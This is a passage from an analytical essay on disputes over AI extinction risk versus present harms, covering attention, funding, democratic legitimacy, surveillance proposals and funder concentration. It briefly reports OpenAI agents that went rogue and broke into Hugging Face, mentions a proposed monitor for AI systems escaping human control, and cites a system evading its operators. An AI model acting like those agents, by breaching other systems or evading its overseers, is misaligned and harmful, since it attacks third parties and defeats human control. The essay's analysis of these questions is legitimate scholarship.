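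Some defenders of technical prioritization doubt that attention is a fixed quantity. They cite Grunewald, who in 2023 looked for signs that concern about extinction was distracting from present harms in new policies, Google searches, social media followers and grants. In Grunewald's model of searches from January 2022 onwards, when interest in extinction risk from AI rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by about as much. Most of the other topics showed no clear change. The model assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Grunewald admitted that the evidence was weak.

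Grunewald also found a case that fits the objection. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, as climate summits discuss global warming rather than habitat loss. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but bias is also an international problem when a few American companies supply models to much of the world. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords, by contrast, called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

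More recent research covers far more documents but doesn't test the claim directly. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the risks in 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents discuss system security, robustness and governance failures more often than most socioeconomic and environmental risks, and they rarely mention environmental harm or the devaluation of human effort.

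This looks like the neglect that critics describe, but talk of extinction may not have caused it. The documents also seldom mention the dangers of interactions among many AI systems, a concern of people who study advanced AI. They often cover national security, which governments have always cared about. The collection includes bills that never passed and mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on workplace discrimination. Hung and colleagues also report the six years together, so their totals can't show whether attention to present harms dropped after extinction became a public topic in 2023. Sorting the same documents by date could answer that question.

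Extinction doesn't dominate news coverage, which is one way for worries to reach legislators. Allaham (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed coverage from 27 countries and found that societal risks ranked first, legal and rights-related risks second, and existential risks fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. The mix may depend on a newspaper's politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that when right-leaning outlets covered one category of risk, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Still, extinction gets so little coverage that it can't have displaced much reporting on other subjects.

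### Money and careers

Bristow and colleagues describe the dispute over resources as one between "Ethics" and "Alignment", stereotypes they use reluctantly because many people fit neither. People on the Ethics side say that devoting money and talent to extinction risk leaves less for present harms. They see the Alignment side as better organised, better at recruiting college students, and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some on the Alignment side deny that there is an imbalance. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing such claims empirically and don't settle the question themselves.

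Defenders of technical prioritization attribute much of the dispute to differing estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard money spent on preventing it as wasted, even if that money would not otherwise have gone to AI ethics. People can therefore agree on how funding is distributed and still disagree about whether concern about extinction is a distraction.

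Grunewald listed some grants to groups that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. So funding for these groups didn't collapse. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so any effect on funding might have appeared only later.

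These figures are three years old, and nobody seems to publish a yearly total for work on present harms. Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly, so the gap has probably widened, but that could happen without any donor moving money from present harms to AI safety.

Much of the funding for AI safety comes from donors who compare very different causes. If Coefficient Giving had not been concerned about extinction risk, it would more likely have spent the money on global health or farm animals than on audits of hiring software. Srinivasan's question about anti-malarial nets is therefore a better challenge to these donors than the complaint that they diverted money from AI ethics.

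The complaint is more plausible about careers. A computer science student who is worried about what AI does to society could easily go into alignment or work on present harms, and her choice may depend on who recruits her first. McAleese's staff counts can't show how often this happens, because they don't record what people would otherwise have done. A survey could ask alignment researchers what they would be doing instead. If most of them named unrelated jobs, such as writing software for a bank, the field would have taken few people from work on present harms.

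### Handling both kinds of risk together

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, thinks we should attend to both present harms and the risk of extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they treat many patients as possible heart attack victims, knowing that most will turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous.

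Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk for a danger to eight billion people. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside would have to be almost certain that it won't happen, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had grounds for such confidence.

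He gives three reasons for dealing with ordinary and extreme risks together: regulators will have to handle both, decisions made now may limit later ones, and separate specialisms may waste effort. The first two are convincing. A duty to report serious incidents could cover both a discriminatory system and one that evades its operators. The third is in tension with the argument for dividing labour, but Bristow and colleagues suggest a compromise in which separate teams within one institution handle different concerns.

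Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems got 21.6%.

But Price's principle covers when to take a risk seriously, not how much attention to give it. If a committee gives three of its ten hearing days to extinction, it has three fewer for present harms and everything else, though that may be the right choice.

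Price's answer to critics who say that extinction talk serves the companies is weaker. *Nature* had argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price treats this mainly as an attack on scientists' motives, and replies that some of the most distinguished people in the field, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, share the concern. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are insincere, but a sincere and accurate warning can still be useful to a company. Bristow and colleagues explain that it can make a product look powerful, attract staff and investors, and let executives call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell. The low bar for taking extinction seriously does not answer this criticism.

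Swoboda and colleagues have a better reply, which is that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation. The 2026 elections gave it some support. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law, would have been odd if such laws mostly helped the industry. (Anthropic, which funds the other side, may see its interests differently.)

But that law applies to large AI developers and does not help job applicants whom an employer's software wrongly rejects. So even if extinction talk does not prevent regulation, critics can still be right that it affects which products legislators regulate. The article on the Global Digital Compact adds that neither a focus on extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do to poorer countries, and cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before chatbots.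 A regulator who followed Price's advice and gave equal time to bias and extinction could still fail to consult anyone in Kenya.

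## Who decides, and who gains power

The arguments from division of labour, neglectedness and nonpartisanship hardly address who makes decisions about AI, including whether anyone in Kenya has a say. They concern how people should use their own time and money. A foundation could hire engineers and political scientists in the ideal proportion, spend every dollar where it does the most good and endorse no party, yet it would still choose for itself which risks matter, and its grantees would still depend on one donor. If a government took over every large data centre because of the foundation's research, none of the three principles would stop officials from using the centres to spy on opponents.

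The principles can even make matters worse. Neglected fields have few funders, so a donor who looks for such fields will often become the main one. Anybody who added $9 million to AI safety in 2017 would have supplied half the field's funding. Advisers who stay on good terms with both parties will also advise whichever one abuses its powers. Engineers who leave politics to other people depend on those people being independent of the engineers' employers and donors, and they may not be.

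### Speaking for people who can't vote

Defenders answer the legitimacy objection by saying that people can worry about extinction without holding an unusual philosophy. In *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, Belfield argues that longtermism doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, and he credits Ord with showing its affinities with conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to the past. He says it doesn't depend on transhumanism either. Supporters of Ord's Long Reflection want humanity to put off enhancing people and settling much of space until the reflection ends. If people then chose to stay human and on Earth, longtermists wouldn't necessarily think humanity had destroyed its potential.

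The reply works for extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. But agreeing that extinction is terrible doesn't settle how much risk to run. Of two people who dread it equally, one may accept a 1% chance of it in return for a machine that might cure most diseases, while the other would refuse even a one-in-a-million chance. A laboratory that trains such a machine acts on the first person's view. Ord wants humanity to reach safety before it decides on its goals. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are in that plan, and point out that people need some idea of a good future before they can say which dangers to avoid on the way. For example, a transhumanist regards slower technological progress as a danger, while others fear faster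 progress.

Belfield adds that future generations have no voice or vote and can do nothing to affect us, an imbalance he compares to racism and colonialism. If he is right, their interests should count, but it doesn't follow that any particular person may speak for them. One person might demand a halt to AI on behalf of people in the twenty-second century, and another might answer that a halt would deny those same people medical cures. A child's guardian has to answer to a court and eventually to the child, but neither of these advocates will ever have to answer to the people they claim to represent. That is a reason to check them more carefully than ordinary politicians.

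Critics face the same difficulty. When Cremer and Kemp announced their paper, one commenter complained that they hadn't mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy relies partly on self-interest, since voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that might kill them. That is a good reason to expect caution about AI in the next few decades, but a weak one when the harm arrives in 2200. Cremer and Kemp also mention citizens' assemblies on climate change, which have recommended laws against ecocide and policy changes in many sectors. People who deliberate may therefore make some sacrifices for later generations, though climate change also threatens people now alive.

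Cremer and Kemp argue that existential-risk scholars are deliberately gaining influence, in reply to the possible defense that these scholars only write papers and decide nothing. The UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk in a report, Boris Johnson cited Ord when he was prime minister, and a British think tank passed the scholars' advice on to the government. So Cremer and Kemp want policies for reducing existential risk to go through deliberative assemblies and then be put to a larger group of citizens for approval. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define democracy as equal power for a diverse public that deliberates and then aggregates its preferences, for instance by majority vote. They also expect diverse groups to reason better, citing models in which a varied group of problem-solvers beat a more uniform group whose members were individually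 more accurate. Such models are only weak evidence that a real assembly would judge a technical safety plan well.

They leave the practical details open. If organisers drew 100 people by lot from the whole world, about 4 would come from the United States and 17 from China, the countries with the leading AI companies, and nearly 80 from elsewhere. Somebody would have to choose the experts who briefed them, and many of the obvious candidates would belong to the field whose advice the assembly was judging. Somebody would also have to persuade the American and Chinese governments to accept the verdict.

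Read literally, the proposal covers policies that reduce risk but not decisions that create it. A scholar's plan for a moratorium would have to wait for the assembly while a company kept training its models. Cremer and Kemp clearly don't want that, since they write that choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour. But an assembly could stop a company only with legal power over it, which for now would have to come from national legislatures. A national assembly whose recommendations the government had to answer in public would be much easier to set up. It would leave most of the world unrepresented but give the public more influence than it has now.

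### Surveillance and emergency powers

Critics who raise the misuse objection often point to Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". As Cremer and Kemp describe it, Bostrom considers four ways in which technology could put a civilisation in danger:

- almost anyone might be able to make a weapon of mass destruction;
- a state might be able to destroy others without fear of retaliation;
- an experiment might go catastrophically wrong;
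- many people might each do a little damage that adds up to disaster.

The surveillance Nick Bostrom explored would be part of a wider system of global governance. State employees called freedom officers would monitor everyone's wearable "freedom tag" and could send drones or police to intervene, and an AI system would watch the officers for misuse.

Belfield objects that surveillance of individuals achieves too little when states and companies create most of the danger. In an invented example, states and companies account for 9.5 percentage points of a 10% risk of catastrophe, and individuals and small groups for the other 0.5. Surveillance that halved the risk from individuals and small groups would lower the total by 0.25 points. If it also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 1 point, and tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe, it would do four times as much harm as good. But if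 new technology raised their share to 4 points, the same surveillance would remove 2 points of risk and do more good than harm.

Belfield's conclusion depends on facts that AI might change. Anthropic already blocks requests for help with biological weapons, partly because a capable enough model could help a small group make one. Belfield considers a world in which anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon, but he treats it as contrived. He refers to standard responses to such cases, such as disputing the example or pointing out that it is a problem for other moral theories too.

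Even if he is right about the facts, he has rejected one proposal without answering Hobson and Corry's fear that powerful states will define humanity's interests as their own. According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom argued in 2002 that if a country went ahead with an extinction-level technology outside international control, others should treat the decision as aggression that justified pre-emptively violating its sovereignty. This proposal focuses on states, as Belfield thinks prevention should, but a great power could use it as a pretext for war. If states are a main source of the danger, giving them emergency powers is also more worrying.

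His focus on states and companies does favour some safer remedies, however. He recommends arms control, which restricts the governments that sign it, whereas mass surveillance gives them a new power over everyone else. AI rules can differ in the same way. A register of organisations that own more than 10,000 advanced chips would cover mostly large companies and governments, and the law could require warrants for inspections and end the register after five years unless legislators renewed it. A register of everyone who buys a computer would be much more useful to a secret police. Elections alone don't prevent misuse, since an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, but defenders could answer a good part of the misuse objection by proposing limits like these whenever they ask for new powers.

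Governments aren't the only ones who might gain power from fear of AI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", by which he means that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. He was working at OpenAI when he wrote this. His examples include:

- raising a lot of money;
- seeking influence in governments and companies;
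- trying to shape the values of AI systems;
- keeping research and model weights secret;
- preferring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants;
- recruiting students, some of them still in high school.

Ngo thinks the AI safety community tends to act in ways that increase its power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members care about effectiveness, feel that time is short and focus on a fairly uniform elite.

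Outsiders often judge a policy by who gains power from it, because they can't easily tell good motives from selfish ones when both lead to the same actions. Ngo attributes several kinds of backlash to this, including attacks on billionaire funding and on companies that withhold their models, questions about "whose values" AI will follow, and an accelerationist movement that supports open-source AI. He offers no measure of power-seeking, so his comparison with other groups is an impression. Some of the backlash would probably have happened anyway, since people who build on open models have their own reasons to defend them.

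Ngo recommends informing the public and creating mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI. He defends this kind of work partly because it is less likely to look like a bid for power, which won't reassure a critic who cares about who actually has the power. His warning about motives is more useful. He writes that people who think it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will be drawn towards controlling anyone who might spoil the plan. A sincere person could easily go from there to supporting freedom tags, the wearable surveillance devices Bostrom describes.

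A later reviewer thought the post had little practical value because American politics will polarise any prominent issue unless the electoral system changes. The reviewer may be right about the backlash, but the danger of trying to control everyone doesn't depend on the American electoral system.

### Donors and critics

The reception of *Democratising Risk* is an unusually well-documented test of the dependence objection. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they sought out as likely sceptics, and that the published text was version 28. Many effective altruists judged the paper on its arguments and improved it. Others told them that the community welcomed criticism, but then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately warned them that people who criticised central figures could lose access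 to funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether those fears were warranted.

Several funders answered in public under the post. MacAskill said he was sorry about what the two had gone through and invited anyone who wanted money for in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism to email him. One grantmaker wrote that the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions in his decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had predicted trouble hadn't spoken for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

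These statements are good evidence that the funders didn't want to punish critics. But the people who tried to stop the paper were acting on guesses about funders, and scholars who believe that funders punish critics will keep just as quiet if they are wrong. MacAskill's offer could change such guesses, especially if funders published how many critics applied and how many were funded.

Funders also have to tell bad criticism from unwelcome criticism. One commenter thought the paper was poorly argued because it attempted too much, and added that funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others objected strongly, and one called such a responsibility dictatorial. A rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the funder found the criticism bad or just unwelcome, so Cremer's own proposals, which included breaking up large funding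 bodies and making their decisions transparent, would probably help more than funders' goodwill.

### How concentrated the money is

AI safety has more funders than it once did, but one still dominates. Coefficient Giving's commitments equal about 62% of Manifund's rough total for philanthropic spending in 2025 and 54% of its expected total for 2026. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it provided a concentrated share of the money and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. It also reported that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their funding to come from any single source.

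Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient had directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. That is progress, but these donors may not each add an independent judgement if they all follow the same staff's advice.

Much of the field's future funding will come from shares in AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, which would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's latest version, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

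AI nonprofits have different rules on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published no policy on donations from the companies' employees.

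Donors could change the field without interfering in anyone's research. If Anthropic's employees gave to work they admired, groups that test models would probably grow faster than groups that want to stop companies from training them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, goes further and accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, gives no evidence for this.

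The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's rogue agents tests how independent Coefficient Giving's money can be. After the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient helped start Redwood and still funds it. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. So a Facebook fortune helped pay for scrutiny of OpenAI, which is better than having OpenAI pay for it. But OpenAI still chose the investigators and could have refused to let anyone in.

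Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends the arrangement by arguing that philanthropists can act faster than governments and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. TNW objects that the money for scrutinizing these companies will increasingly depend on their value. For example, Nan Ransohoff's projection of $37 billion in giving a year assumes $370 billion of AI wealth and a 10% payout. If share prices halved, the giving would halve too, perhaps just when investors were pressing the companies to cut costs.

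Philanthropic donors outside the AI companies have biases too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body to look for signs that AI systems are escaping human control, with about $50 million for its first two to three years. The paper recommends philanthropy as the main source because a monitor shouldn't depend on the companies it monitors. But it warns that AI safety donors are mostly in the United States and have their own assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk, which could influence what the body looks for. It suggests government money as a partial counterweight.

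### Safety research as a reason to build faster

Companies influence research by doing much of it themselves. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. It also finds that corporate research tends to concentrate on alignment and testing before release, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by the largest technology companies are more insular than others, though that result concerns AI research in general.

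This fits the dependence objection, but cost may explain some of it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It also notes that earlier grant programmes from the British government's AI Security Institute and OpenAI mainly paid for technical work. Companies aren't the only funders with this preference, although some companies also back the British programme.

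Critics suspect that companies also use safety research to justify building faster. Some safety research does help them sell more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the safety and security of AI agents, which can control a user's browser or whole computer, "a key bottleneck to AI adoption". Removing that bottleneck makes agents safer and also leads to wider use of them. Transformer reports that Karnofsky has defended helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". That is sensible if the companies won't slow down anyway, but it leaves out every measure that works by slowing them.

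Companies can also claim that they need to keep up with their rivals to do useful safety research. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues the opposite. If developers release a new generation of models every six months instead of every year, 100 safety researchers can spend only 50 researcher-years on each generation instead of 100. The company would have to double its safety staff to make up the difference, and competition encourages it to put new staff on capabilities instead. A company with frontier models may still be able to do research that nobody else can, but it would get more of that research done if the frontier advanced more slowly.

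Amodei now argues for using the extra time from slower development to do safety research, which is the reverse of using safety to justify speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses his proposal using a model of a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, slowing capability research gives that progress more time, while extra computing power for safety adds relatively little. The company could then announce a much larger safety budget and achieve less than it would by waiting a few months.

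The evidence on what companies put first is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety. He is only one witness, though a well-placed one. Anthropic's delay of its next model in November points the other way. A better test would be what a company does when its safety team reports that it can't show a model is safe. The research restrains the company if it holds the model back, but mostly reassures customers and regulators if it releases the model anyway. Anthropic's delay doesn't settle the question, because by Amodei's account no such finding prompted it.
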